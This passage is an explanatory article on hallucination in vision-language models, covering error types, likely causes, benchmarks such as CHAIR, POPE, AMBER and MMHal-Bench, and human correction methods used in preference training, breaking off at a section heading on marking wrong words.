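# Reducing hallucination in vision-language models with fine-grained human correction

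## Vision-language models and what counts as a hallucination

A vision-language model is an AI system that takes an image and text as input and produces text. People use these models to describe photographs, read documents and charts, and answer questions about pictures. Well-known examples are GPT-4V, Gemini and the open-source LLaVA family. Research papers also call them multimodal large language models or LVLMs. The models often mention things that the picture does not show, and researchers call such statements hallucinations.

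One way to reduce hallucinations is to have people correct only the wrong words in a model's responses. The model is then trained on pairs of original and corrected responses, which makes it more likely to produce the corrected words and less likely to produce the original ones. In *RLHF-V*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) presented what they described as the first framework of this kind for vision-language models. How much this method can reduce hallucinations depends partly on what counts as an error and where the errors come from.

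### How a model turns an image into text

*MME-Survey* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) divides a typical vision-language model into three parts. An image encoder turns the picture into a list of numerical vectors. A connector converts those vectors into the form the language model uses to represent words. The language model then writes a response based on the converted vectors and the user's text. Yu and colleagues started from Muffin, which joins an encoder called BEiT-3 to Vicuna, a language model with 13 billion parameters.

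The connector can lose visual information before it reaches the language model. LLaVA uses a simple projection, which keeps most of the visual information but produces vectors rather unlike the language model's word vectors. InstructBLIP uses a small set of learned queries to extract information from the image. This gives a better match with language but loses fine detail, according to *Hallucination of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024). A few models, such as Fuyu-8B, have no separate encoder and feed patches of the image to the language model almost directly.

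The response comes out one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. If $V$ stands for the processed image, $T$ for the user's text and $w_1, \dots, w_L$ for the tokens of the response, the model assigns the response the probability

$$p(w_1,\dots,w_L \mid V, T) = \prod_{t=1}^{L} p(w_t \mid w_{<t}, V, T),$$

where $w_{<t}$ means all the tokens before position $t$. The image is thus only one of three things that bear on each new word. After "a man is walking his", the word "dog" is likely whatever the picture shows. And once a wrong word is on the page, it becomes part of the context for every word that follows.

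Training usually has three stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the captions of a very large number of images. If developers built the model from ready-made parts, they often train only the connector at this stage. Instruction tuning then trains the model on requests about images, each with a suitable answer, so that it learns to do what a user asks. Human corrections are used in the last stage, preference training. This stage uses preference pairs, which are two responses to the same image and prompt, one labelled better and one worse, to push the model towards the better response and away from the worse one.

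### Errors about the picture and errors about the world

Research on text-only language models divides hallucinations into factuality errors, which conflict with facts about the world, and faithfulness errors, which conflict with the model's input. Bai and colleagues observe that research on vision-language models concentrates on output that conflicts with the image.

The two can pull apart completely. Show a model a photograph of a red banana and it may answer that the banana is yellow, an example that Bai and colleagues use. As a remark about bananas in general this is fine, but as a description of the photograph it is a hallucination. The reverse also happens. If a model correctly identifies the Eiffel Tower in a photograph and adds that workers finished it in 1920, the date is wrong, but nobody could discover this by looking harder at the picture. (The right date would not be visible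 either, so the test of whether the image supports a statement only makes sense for claims about what the picture shows.)

Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) use "hallucination" more broadly in *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models*, sorting errors into object, instruction and knowledge hallucinations. Their instruction category includes going along with a misleading request, and their knowledge category includes invented facts. Human correction of image descriptions deals almost entirely with object hallucinations, which persist in newer models. On Zhou and colleagues' test, Qwen3-VL-8B did slightly worse on object errors than the older Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

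### The usual types

Suppose a photograph shows a woman in a grey coat on a park bench. A closed book lies on her lap, her dog's leash is looped around the bench, and two ducks swim on a pond behind her. A model might describe this invented scene as follows:

> A woman in a red coat sits on a park bench, reading a book and holding her dog's leash. Three ducks swim on a pond in front of her, and a bicycle leans against the bench.

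The description reads well, and it contains six errors.

| Words in the response | What the photograph shows | Type |
|---|---|---|
| "a bicycle leans against the bench" | no bicycle | object |
| "red coat" | a grey coat | attribute |
| "three ducks" | two ducks | number |
| "in front of her" | the pond is behind her | position |
| "holding her dog's leash" | the leash is around the bench | relation |
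| "reading a book" | the book is closed | action |

Papers classify hallucinations differently. Bai and colleagues use only three types (object, attribute and relation), treating errors in counts and actions as attribute errors and errors in relative position as relation errors. Yu and colleagues treat positions, numbers, attributes and actions as separate types and have no type for relations. Figures for "attribute errors" in different papers may therefore cover quite different mistakes.

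Of the corrections that Yu and colleagues collected on Muffin's responses, 41.2% concerned objects, 20.3% positions, 16.5% numbers, 10.0% attributes and 5.3% actions, with the remainder miscellaneous. A check that looks only for objects absent from the image would therefore miss most of what the annotators fixed. *Detecting and Preventing Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (Gunjal, Yin and Bas, 2023) had already used a broader definition, which covered unfaithful descriptions of objects and of the relationships between them as well as invented objects.

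### Where the border is disputed

A response can also contain statements that are neither visible in the image nor plainly false. If a picture shows a family with suitcases by the sea, "they seem to be on holiday" is a reasonable guess, but they could be moving house, and the picture isn't enough to tell. Whether an annotator removes the statement depends on how strict they are.

When Yu and colleagues compared example responses side by side, they highlighted "unreasonable extensions" separately from hallucinations. In one comparison, the model LLaVA-RLHF was asked when a photograph of a kitchen was taken. It answered that it was daytime and argued that the bottles and bowls on view supported this, since people tend to prepare meals during the day. The bottles and bowls may well be there, but the argument is poor. Yu and colleagues' own model mentioned a "welcoming and inviting atmosphere"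 in its answer to the same question, which is hard to call either true or false. According to *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (2025), Gunjal and colleagues' dataset, M-HalDetect, also separates subjective analysis from factual error.

Most of this literature does not count omissions as hallucinations. Bai and colleagues acknowledge missing objects as a failure but set them aside because people mind them less, citing a movie-description challenge in which human judges cared more about correctness than specificity. Under this definition, a model that describes only the woman on the bench makes no errors, and a model can lower its hallucination rate simply by saying less. Researchers therefore also need to measure coverage, the share of the objects in the image that the response mentions.

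Si, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Two Causes, Not One*, count omission as a hallucination and argue that it has its own cause. In their main example, a person is holding a spoon, and the model answers "no" when asked whether there is a spoon. The model's internal attention maps focus on the right spot, which suggests to them that the model detected the spoon but gave that evidence too little weight. But "no" is a false statement about the image, so this case would also be a hallucination under the ordinary definition. It is harder to decide whether leaving the spoon out of a general description counts as a hallucination, and a yes-or-no question cannot test for that kind of omission.

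*Agentic AI and Large Language Models in Radiology* uses a broader definition, which counts the omission of essential information from a report as hallucination, alongside false findings. That seems right for a radiology report, where a missed fracture matters at least as much as an invented one. For a holiday photo, a definition that counts only false statements is easier to apply, because no description mentions everything.

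### Where the errors come from

Some errors begin in the training text. Developers collect captions from the web, and many mention things that the image does not contain. Yu and colleagues argue that training on such pairs amounts to teaching the model to hallucinate. Instruction data has a similar problem. For LLaVA and many later models, developers had ChatGPT or GPT-4 write the questions and answers from text annotations of an image, without access to the image. Any detail that ChatGPT or GPT-4 added to make an answer sound natural went into the training set as though it were visible. Bai and colleagues add that these datasets contain few questions whose right answer is "no", which may explain why models trained on them tend to say "yes".

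Some evidence supports the data explanation. When Yu and colleagues trained Muffin further on VQAv2, a set of image questions with human-written answers, the share of responses containing a hallucination fell from 74.7% to 65.1% in their human evaluation. This fits the idea that clean text repairs some of the damage, but it does not show that clean text caused the drop. Answers in VQAv2 are often a single word, and training on short answers may change how much a model describes.

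Random cropping is another possible cause of hallucination. To add variety, developers often train on a random section of each image but keep the original caption. If the crop removes a dog that the caption mentions, the model could learn to mention dogs it cannot see. Yu and colleagues trained their model without cropping, then tested the effect of adding it back. On their 146 test samples, responses with any hallucination rose from 55.5% to 59.6%, a difference of only about six responses. Responses with position errors rose from 7.5% to 13.7%. Responses with object errors, which should have become more common if cropping teaches models to mention missing objects, fell from 21.9% to 18.5%. Cropping plausibly makes models worse at telling where things are, but the evidence that it makes them invent objects is weak.

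Other explanations concern how the trained model weighs the image against the text. The language model is usually much larger than the image encoder and was trained on far more data, so its learned associations can override the image, as with the yellow banana. *NoLan* (2026) compares the predictions a model makes when given the image with those its language component makes from text alone. The two are more similar when the model hallucinates. This is a correlation, but it is what one would expect if the image had little effect in those cases.

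*FADE* (2026) looks for where hallucinations arise inside the network. A language model alternates between attention modules, which gather information from the image and the earlier text, and feed-forward modules, which process that information. In this analysis, attention moves the prediction towards the correct answer, and the feed-forward modules in layers 16 to 22 can then push it back towards what is linguistically likely. The proposed remedy is to weaken those modules, which requires no retraining. Bai and colleagues report that as a response grows, attention shifts from the image to the text already written, which may make the problem worse.

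Vision-language models can hallucinate objects that are typical of a scene. Yu and colleagues found that several models' responses mentioned a person whenever the image showed a street. To measure the effect, they took four settings (living room, kitchen, bathroom and street), picked the ten most common objects in each, and compared how often models hallucinated those objects in that setting and across all images. Averaged over the four settings, LLaVA-1.5's rate was 9.2 percentage points higher in the matching setting than across all images. Qwen-VL, however, hallucinated bathroom objects slightly less often in bathrooms.

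Researchers disagree about whether these hallucinations come from language habits. Si and colleagues think they come from the link between vision and words. In their example, the model is shown a toilet and reports a sink. The two appeared together so often in training that the model treats part of the toilet as visual evidence of a sink. If so, making the model rely more on the image could make the problem worse. They tested a method meant to do roughly that, which contrasts the model's predictions on the original image with those on a distorted copy. On LLaVA-1.5, it reduced wrong "no" answers but increased wrong "yes" answers.

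A weak encoder is another possible cause, and Bai and colleagues list it among the main ones. A weak encoder also limits what corrections can do. Training on corrected text may teach a model to stop guessing the number of ducks, but it cannot teach the model to give the right number if the encoder's output lacks that detail.

Yu and colleagues see the underlying problem as a gap in training. Pretraining and instruction tuning give the model text to imitate but never show it responses to avoid, so it is hard for the model to learn to distinguish a reasonable generalisation from an invention. Corrections are meant to fill this gap, whichever of the causes above produced the error.

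### Why it matters, and what "trustworthy" means here

Blind and low-vision people are among the heaviest users of image description, and they often cannot check whether a description is correct. OpenAI's *GPTV System Card* (September 2023) reports on the test of Be My AI, an app that describes photographs for blind users. The app gave one tester a confident description of a menu item that was not on the menu. Be My Eyes, the company behind the app, warned people not to rely on it for reading prescriptions, checking ingredients for allergens or crossing the street.

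Even small mistakes can matter. Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025), in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, give the examples of a model reading "6mg" as "8mg" and describing a cleaning product as shampoo. In their study, 15 blind and low-vision participants identified unreliable claims 4.9 times as well when they could compare several descriptions of an image as when they had just one.

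Users do catch some errors, mostly when they already know something about the answer. A participant in *Misfitting With AI* (2024) could tell that Be My AI had given the wrong order for a row of buttons. The 19 people interviewed in *More Than Just Access* (Dey, Saifuzzaman and Akter, 2026) preferred human help for medical, financial and navigation tasks. That is sensible, but they have to know in advance which questions will be important.

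The same problem occurs in radiology, where readers can see the image. *Visual Large Language Models in Radiology* (von der Stück, Vuskov and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 180 medical images, each with and without clinical background. Radiologists found fabricated findings in 74.4% of the 2,520 resulting assessments. The models date from early 2025 or before and saw one image per case, so the figure is weak evidence about current systems in a full clinical workflow. Invented findings often fit the model's proposed diagnosis, which makes them harder to notice than an error such as labelling a knee as a shoulder.

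Papers on human correction use "trustworthy" in a much narrower sense than a doctor or a blind user would. Yu and colleagues use trustworthiness to mean how well a model avoids hallucination, and they measure helpfulness separately. By contrast, *Unveiling Trust in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) divides trustworthiness into truthfulness, robustness, safety, fairness and privacy. Avoiding hallucination is only part of truthfulness, since a model can describe a photograph perfectly and still get the history of the building in it wrong. A model that rarely hallucinates could also violate privacy by reading out a stranger's address from an envelope in the picture.

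## How hallucination is measured

Researchers measure hallucination in two main ways. They have a model describe an image and look for mistakes in the description, or they ask it questions about the image whose answers they already know. Descriptions are closer to what people use these models for, but someone has to decide which statements are wrong. Questions are easier to mark, especially if the only possible answers are "yes" and "no", but a model can answer them correctly and still invent things when it describes the same image.

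### Checking a description against a list of objects

The most common measure of hallucination in descriptions is CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), which Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues introduced in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (2018). At the time, researchers mostly scored captions by how closely they matched captions written by people, so a caption could score well even if it mentioned objects that weren't in the image. In one example, a model described a woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench, but there was no bench. That caption scored 0.87 on CIDEr, a standard measure of similarity to human captions, while a correct caption without the bench scored 0.54.

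CHAIR relies on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs in which annotators have marked the objects from 80 categories, such as person, dog and dining table. To score a caption, a program splits it into words, turns plurals into singulars and uses a list of synonyms to match words to categories, so that "player" counts as a person. The program handles two-word names separately so that "hot dog" doesn't count as a dog.

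The program then compares the objects in the caption with COCO's labels for the image and with the captions people wrote for it. An object that appears in neither counts as a hallucination. Rohrbach and colleagues used both sources because each has gaps. COCO has a label for dining tables but not for coffee tables, and people who write captions leave out much of what they see. When the program used only one source, it reported more hallucinations, many of them wrongly.

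For a response $r$, let $M_r$ be the set of objects it mentions and $G_r$ the set of objects known to be in the image. Over $N$ responses, the two rates are

$$\text{mention-level rate}=\frac{\sum_r |M_r\setminus G_r|}{\sum_r |M_r|},\qquad \text{response-level rate}=\frac{|\{r : M_r\setminus G_r\neq\varnothing\}|}{N}.$$

The mention-level rate is the share of object mentions that are wrong. The response-level rate is the share of responses that contain at least one wrong object. Papers usually write these rates as CHAIR$_i$ and CHAIR$_s$, where the "s" stands for "sentence". Rohrbach and colleagues found a wrong object in between 7.4% and 17.7% of the short captions they tested, depending on the model. Current models often write whole paragraphs, and a single wrong object makes the entire response count as hallucinated.

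Response length has a large effect on the measured hallucination rate. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du et al., 2023) showed this by giving five models two similar prompts, "Generate a short caption of the image" and "Provide a brief description of the given image". The second prompt raised LLaVA's response-level rate from 32.7% to 62.7%. mPLUG-Owl's rate rose from 25.4% to 76.8%, and its responses became nearly three times as long. InstructBLIP wrote very short captions for both prompts and stayed below 4%.

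Object HalBench, one of the tests Yu and colleagues used for their corrected model, applies the CHAIR method to detailed descriptions. They used eight differently worded prompts to make the results more stable. Other researchers run CHAIR with different settings. *Learning to Instruct for Visual Instruction Tuning* (2025) used 500 randomly chosen COCO images and let the model write up to 512 tokens. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) used the same token limit and a single prompt, "Please help me describe the image in detail." A CHAIR figure from one paper therefore can't be compared directly with an Object HalBench figure from another, even though the formulas are the same.

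### A worked example

Take the invented description of a park bench from the previous section:

> A woman in a red coat sits on a park bench, reading a book and holding her dog's leash. Three ducks swim on a pond in front of her, and a bicycle leans against the bench.

Suppose COCO's labels for the photograph are person, bench, book, bird and handbag. The handbag is by the woman's feet, and the dog is out of the frame. Suppose also a second model wrote only "A woman sits on a bench."

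In this notation, coverage is $|M_r\cap G_r|/|G_r|$. Some papers call it object recall. Precision is the share of mentioned objects that are really there, which is one minus the mention-level rate. F1 combines precision $P$ and coverage $C$ into a single number:

$$F_1=\frac{2PC}{P+C}.$$

Coats, leashes and ponds are not among COCO's 80 categories, so the program ignores them. Counting each object once per response gives the following results.

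| | Long description | Short description | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects mentioned | person, bench, book, dog, bird, bicycle | person, bench | 8 mentions |
| Objects not in the labels | dog, bicycle | none | 2 mentions |
| Mention-level rate | 2/6 = 33% | 0/2 = 0% | 2/8 = 25% |
| Response-level rate | 1/1 = 100% | 0/1 = 0% | 1/2 = 50% |
| Coverage | 4/5 = 80% | 2/5 = 40% | 6/10 = 60% |
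| F1 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.67 |

For the long description, precision is 4/6 and coverage is 4/5, which gives an F1 of 8/11, or 0.73.

CHAIR detects only one of the six errors in the long description, the bicycle, because the other five don't involve an absent object. It also counts the dog as a hallucination, although the description mentions only the dog's leash. Half of the 33% mention-level rate therefore comes from a false positive, even though the rate looks reasonable for this response.

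F1 is higher for the long description, even though the short one contains no errors. F1 gives precision and coverage equal weight, but a reader who can't check the picture may care much more about precision and so prefer the short description.

### AMBER and the measurement of coverage

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) designed *AMBER* partly to avoid familiar images. Developers had trained so many models on the standard annotated datasets that scores on those images were probably too high. AMBER's 1,004 images came from the test sets of open datasets and from copyright-free image sites. Annotators listed every visible object, including background objects such as the floor, as well as absent objects that a model would be likely to hallucinate in that scene.

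The model receives the prompt "Describe this image." A program extracts the nouns from its response, discards any that are not on AMBER's overall list of objects, and computes four scores. Each final score is the average over all responses.

| AMBER's name | What it measures | Result for the two park-bench responses |
|---|---|---|
| CHAIR | mention-level rate | 17% |
| Hal | response-level rate | 50% |
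| Cover | coverage | 60% |
| Cog | share of mentions that are on the list of objects a model would be likely to imagine | 8%, if that list includes "bicycle" but not "dog" |

The first figure is 17% here but 25% in the worked example because AMBER averages the rates of the two responses (33% and 0%), whereas the worked example pools all eight mentions. The difference matters most when some responses are much longer than others.

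Coverage is useful because the two hallucination rates can rank models differently. In Wang and colleagues' 2023 results, GPT-4V had a lower mention-level rate than Qwen-VL (4.6% against 5.5%) but a higher response-level rate (30.7% against 23.6%). GPT-4V covered 67.1% of the objects, compared with 49.4% for Qwen-VL. It mentioned more objects, so it had more chances to make at least one mistake per response. *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) also reports coverage alongside CHAIR.

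AMBER's scores for descriptions cover only objects. The benchmark has separate yes-or-no questions about attributes and relations, but the relation questions cover only whether two objects are in direct contact, so they would not reveal that a model had put a pond on the wrong side of a bench.

### Yes-or-no questions

Li and colleagues wanted a test that depended less on the prompt and on the length of the response. Their solution was POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), in which every question has the form "Is there a dog in the image?" The most common version uses 500 COCO images with at least three labelled objects each. The model answers six questions per image, three about objects that are there and three about objects that are not. POPE has three versions, or splits, which differ in how the absent objects are chosen:

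- In the random split, they are any COCO objects missing from the image.
- In the popular split, they are the missing objects that appear most often in the dataset as a whole.
- In the adversarial split, they are the missing objects that most often appear together with the objects in the image.

The popular and adversarial splits are meant to be harder. Li and colleagues examined four models' descriptions and found that roughly half of the hallucinated objects were among the ten most common in COCO. In pictures of dining tables, the models also frequently hallucinated objects that often appear beside one.

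Each split has 3,000 questions, and the "yes" questions are the same in all three. *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* (2025) used a larger version with 27,000 questions, which adds images from two other datasets, A-OKVQA and GQA.

POPE's main score is also called F1, but it differs from the F1 in the worked example. Precision here is the share of the model's "yes" answers that are correct, and recall is the share of questions with the correct answer "yes" that the model gets right. A program that always answered "yes" would have a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 66.7%. In Li and colleagues' test, LLaVA answered "yes" to 95% of the questions in the random split and got an F1 of 68.7%. A model can therefore get an F1 that sounds mediocre while barely using the image.

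In AMBER's yes-or-no test, precision and recall refer to the questions whose right answer is "no". LLaVA's recall was 99.8% on POPE's random split and 21.0% on AMBER. The questions differ, but most of that gap probably comes from LLaVA's tendency to answer "yes", which raises its recall on POPE and lowers it on AMBER.

### Wrong answers in POPE

POPE takes its answers from COCO's labels, some of which are wrong. Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *RePOPE*, had two people recheck all 500 images. Of the questions with the official answer "yes", 9.3% had the wrong answer and another 13.8% were ambiguous. The errors included a scooter labeled as a motorcycle and parsley labeled as broccoli. The ambiguous cases included a teddy bear, which may or may not count as a bear.

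The "no" answers were more reliable, with 1.7% wrong and 4.3% ambiguous. In these cases, the original annotators had usually overlooked something small, such as a person behind glass. These problems were rarest in the random split. In the adversarial split, 2.2% of the "no" answers were wrong and 7.3% were ambiguous, probably because an object that usually appears with the others in a picture is more likely to be there too.

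Neuhaus and Hein corrected the wrong answers, removed the ambiguous questions and compared the scores of 17 models before and after. The table shows some of the largest changes, averaged over the three splits.

| Model | Rank on POPE | Rank on RePOPE | F1 on POPE | F1 on RePOPE | "Yes" answers on POPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B | 1 | 10 | 90.1% | 91.3% | 54.0% |
| Ovis2-4B | 3 | 1 | 89.9% | 94.2% | 46.0% |
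| LLaVA-NeXT-Llama | 7 | 16 | 89.3% | 89.8% | 52.2% |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 12 | 2 | 88.7% | 94.1% | 43.7% |
| PaliGemma2-3B | 14 | 4 | 87.4% | 92.9% | 41.2% |

The wrong labels had favored models that readily answered "yes". If COCO's label for a scooter was "motorcycle", a model that agreed got a point, and a more careful model lost one. Ovis2-4B appeared to miss 206 objects per split on the original labels, but missed 56 on the new ones. The ranking changed so much partly because the original scores were close. Only 1.4 percentage points separated the top twelve models on POPE, far less than the share of questions with doubtful answers.

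Many models now get more than 90% of both the "yes" and the "no" questions right, so POPE can show little further improvement. Some of the remaining errors are due to wrong labels or ambiguous questions. *SpecLook* (2026) tested a system that answers some questions after a single look at the image and examines the image further for the rest. According to the original labels, 234 of its single-look answers were wrong. With RePOPE's labels, 137 of these were right, 41 were answers to ambiguous questions, and the other 56 were wrong.

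### Open questions marked by GPT-4

In *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) objected that a model's yes-or-no answers sometimes disagree with its own detailed descriptions. They wrote MMHal-Bench, a set of 96 open-ended questions of eight types, covering twelve kinds of object. Some questions are about attributes, counting or spatial relations, and others are about something that isn't in the picture. The images come from the validation and test sets of OpenImages rather than from COCO. To make the test hard, the researchers chose questions that made an early 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA hallucinate.

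GPT-4 decides whether each response contains a hallucination, without access to the image. It receives the question, the response, the names of some objects in the image and an answer written by a person. Sun and colleagues compared its decisions with human ones for two models, LLaVA and IDEFICS, and found 94% agreement.

Yu and colleagues tried the same test and concluded that GPT-4 could not reliably detect hallucinations, because the text it received about each image was incomplete. If a response mentions a lamp that is in the picture but not in the text, a judge working from the text alone cannot tell whether the lamp is real. The researchers kept GPT-4's score for how informative a response was and had people decide whether it contained a hallucination. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because the 94% figure concerns two early models, whose errors may have been easier to recognise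 from a short reference answer.

Short or evasive responses can also score well on MMHal-Bench, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge. In one of their experiments, adding 83,000 yes-or-no questions to LLaVA's instruction data raised its MMHal-Bench score from 1.3 to 2.0, nearly as high as the 2.1 that their complete method reached with a model of the same size. The POPE score also rose, from 76.0 to 82.0. But on LLaVA-Bench, where GPT-4 rates the quality of conversations, descriptions and reasoning, the score fell from 81.0 to 30.4. The model had probably learned to answer briefly, which helped on both hallucination tests but made it much worse at conversation and description. Sun and colleagues recommend using MMHal-Bench together with LLaVA-Bench.

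### Responses marked by people

Yu and colleagues built MHumanEval because existing tests covered only common objects or consisted mainly of questions with short answers. Its 146 samples are 50 requests for descriptions from Object HalBench and the 96 questions from MMHal-Bench. Annotators mark the wrong parts of each response and label them as errors about objects, positions, numbers or other things. The score is the response-level hallucination rate, overall and for each type of error.

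This test measures what a reader would call a hallucination most directly of the tests described here. It is slow because people have to read a new set of responses for every new model, and its sample is small. In 2023, GPT-4V had a response-level hallucination rate of 45.9% (67 of 146 responses). The 95% confidence interval runs from about 38% to 54%, so a difference of a few points between two models may be due to chance. About two thirds of the samples are questions that Sun and colleagues chose because LLaVA failed on them, so although the result is useful for comparing models, it doesn't estimate how often a model hallucinates in ordinary use.

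GPT-4V's response-level hallucination rate depends heavily on the test. It was 13.6% on Object HalBench, 30.7% on AMBER, 31.3% on MMHal-Bench with human marking and 45.9% on MHumanEval. The MMHal-Bench rate is 30 responses out of 96. If MHumanEval used the same human labels for those responses, its other 37 responses with hallucinations must have been among its 50 detailed descriptions. People would then have found an error in about 74% of those descriptions, while the automatic check on Object HalBench found a wrong object in 13.6%. The samples are not identical, but the gap is far too large for that to explain all of it. Most errors in long descriptions seem to be of kinds that CHAIR doesn't look for.

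### How reliable the tests are

In *Measuring the Measurers*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) evaluated the benchmarks themselves, using methods psychologists use to assess questionnaires. They ran each benchmark on 20 versions of nine open-source models, then repeated it once with a different random seed and once with reworded prompts. For a sample of the responses, they compared the automatic results with human judgments. The table gives the correlation between the two sets of model scores in each comparison, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

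| Test | Same test repeated | Reworded prompts | Human judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPE | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.96 |
| AMBER, yes-or-no questions | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.93 |
| AMBER, descriptions | 0.94 | 0.53 | 0.88 |
| MMHal-Bench | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.75 |

The yes-or-no tests give nearly the same result each time they are run, but the result depends heavily on how the questions are worded. When Yan and colleagues reworded the questions in the negative, which reversed the correct answers, Qwen-VL's accuracy on POPE fell from 79.1% to 50.0%, and it answered "no" to almost every negative question. Another model, Otter, answered "yes" more than three quarters of the time with either wording. Yan and colleagues call this response bias, a tendency to give a particular answer regardless of the image.

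Response bias is a real problem, but rewording the questions as negatives makes it look worse than it is. Negative questions are harder to understand, and in English, "no" is an ambiguous answer to "Is there no dog in the image?", so some of the lost accuracy may come from trouble with negation. The models were also old. The 17 newer models that Neuhaus and Hein tested said "yes" to between 40% and 58% of POPE's questions, so none was as biased as LLaVA.

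For descriptions, rewording the prompt mainly changes the length. One version of InstructBLIP wrote an average of 81 words in response to "Describe the image." and 11 words in response to "Provide a description of the image." Switching to the second prompt lowered its mention-level hallucination rate on AMBER from 8.5% to 3.1% without changing the model, an improvement as large as many that papers report for a new method.

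Rewording affects open questions less, but the language model that judges the answers adds noise. When Yan and colleagues repeated a test scored by GPT-4o, the models' rankings changed. On GAVIE, another benchmark judged by a language model, Otter came third in one run and outside the top five in the other. GPT-4o's scores also agreed less with human judgment than the yes-or-no test results did.

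POPE's results have a correlation of 0.96 with human judgment. People were checking the models' answers to POPE's own questions, so the correlation shows that the automatic marking works, but not that a model with a good POPE score writes accurate descriptions. Yan and colleagues judged 16% of the POPE questions they sampled to be invalid, which is consistent with the roughly 15% that Neuhaus and Hein later found to be wrong or ambiguous.

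Yan and colleagues built a benchmark, HQH, to avoid some of these weaknesses. It has 4,000 open questions, which they checked by hand. The judge checks whether the main answer is right and then counts any other false claims, which is a more concrete task than grading how badly a response hallucinates. The benchmark's scores had a correlation of 0.99 with scores from reworded prompts and 0.96 with human judgment. These are good results, though it helps that the same people designed both the benchmark and the criteria. GPT-4o did best of the 30 models and versions they tested, with an error in 37.0% of its responses.

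### How current models do

The most recent results for leading models come from UniHall, a test Zhou and colleagues published in 2026. It has 2,170 questions, 900 of them yes-or-no and the rest open. GPT-5.2 hallucinated in 27.7% of its responses and Gemini 3 Pro in 32.2%, but these overall rates include invented facts and failures to refuse unsuitable requests. The rates for object errors, which include wrong attributes and relations, are closer to what the older tests measure.

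| Model | All object errors | Existence | Attributes | Relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21.7% | 14.0% | 21.1% | 31.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 21.5% | 16.0% | 21.0% | 29.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 22.5% | 14.5% | 23.3% | 28.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27.6% | 23.0% | 26.5% | 35.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 27.3% | 22.0% | 26.0% | 37.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 23.9% | 9.5% | 27.8% | 27.0% |

Neither the GPT-5 series nor Gemini improved much from one version to the next. All six models made more mistakes about attributes and relations than about whether an object was there. On existence questions, the small open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B did better than any of the larger systems.

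The absolute figures are probably too high. Zhou and colleagues compared their automatic measure with human judgments and found that it caught 90.5% of the responses that people considered hallucinated. But its F1 was only 0.683, which implies that people saw no hallucination in about 45% of the responses it flagged. These errors also make it hard to interpret small differences between models, such as the one between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

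Zhou and colleagues also ran a harder version of the test, in which a program searches for changes to the image or the prompt that make a model fail. The program might add irrelevant text, a misleading claim from a supposed authority or a distracting background. GPT-5.2's overall rate rose from 28.2% to 34.2% in this comparison. In the standard test, Gemini 3 Flash correctly said that a picture contained no car, but it changed its answer when the program altered the style of the image and added distractions to the prompt.

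## How people mark and correct a model's errors

People can give feedback on a model's errors by choosing the better of two responses, marking the wrong words in a response, or rewriting those words. The earlier park bench example shows how these methods differ. Response A is the description with six errors, and Response B is another invented response to the same photograph.

> **Response A.** A woman in a red coat sits on a park bench, reading a book and holding her dog's leash. Three ducks swim on a pond in front of her, and a bicycle leans against the bench.
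>
> **Response B.** A woman sits on a park bench with a closed book on her lap. A man stands next to her, and two ducks swim on a pond.

| Type of feedback | What the annotator produces |
|---|---|
| Ranking | Response B has fewer hallucinations. |
| Marking | A woman in a **red** coat sits on a park bench, **reading** a book and **holding** her dog's leash. **Three** ducks swim on a pond **in front of** her, and **a bicycle leans against the bench**. |
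| Rewriting | A woman in a **grey** coat sits on a park bench, **with a closed book on her lap** and her dog's leash **looped around the bench**. **Two** ducks swim on a pond **behind** her. |

The ranking records that B is better but not why, and B still contains a man who isn't in the photograph. Marking the errors shows where they are, but not that the coat is grey. The rewrite shows where A went wrong and what it should have contained.

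### Ranking two responses

Sun and colleagues collected 10,000 comparisons from paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to train their model, LLaVA-RLHF. They took conversations about images from LLaVA's instruction data and had their own model write new versions of the last answer. Workers saw the image, the conversation and two responses, and had to choose the response with fewer hallucinations. If they saw no difference, they had to choose the one that was more helpful or less incorrect. The instructions defined hallucinations as inaccuracies that neither the image nor real-world knowledge supports, so a wrong date for the Eiffel Tower would count too.

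By these rules, a worker should choose response B, which has one error to A's six. But the label applies to the whole response, so the invented man becomes part of the "better" text. An example that Sun and colleagues gave the workers has the same problem. It compares two descriptions of a crowded shopping street. The one labelled better mentions a man holding an umbrella, though the explanation acknowledges that nobody in the picture is holding one. One of the other description's errors is mentioning an Apple store when the picture shows an "Apple shop", a distinction many workers would probably not have made.

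In another example, the label contradicts the explanation. Two responses describe a sleeping cat, and Response 1 is labeled as having fewer hallucinations. According to the explanation, however, Response 1 gets the position of the cat's paws wrong and Response 2 is accurate. This is presumably a slip, but it appeared in the material used to teach workers the task. It also shows how easy it is to lose track of a small error when comparing two long paragraphs.

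Sun and colleagues used the comparisons to train a reward model, which gives each response a single score. In early experiments it sometimes failed to detect hallucinations, so they gave it extra text about the image. This text was five human-written captions for COCO images and three written explanations of the answer for questions from the A-OKVQA dataset. If none of the five captions mentions a man next to the woman, that is some evidence that he isn't there. But the reward model could also penalize true details that the captions leave out.

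### Marking the wrong words

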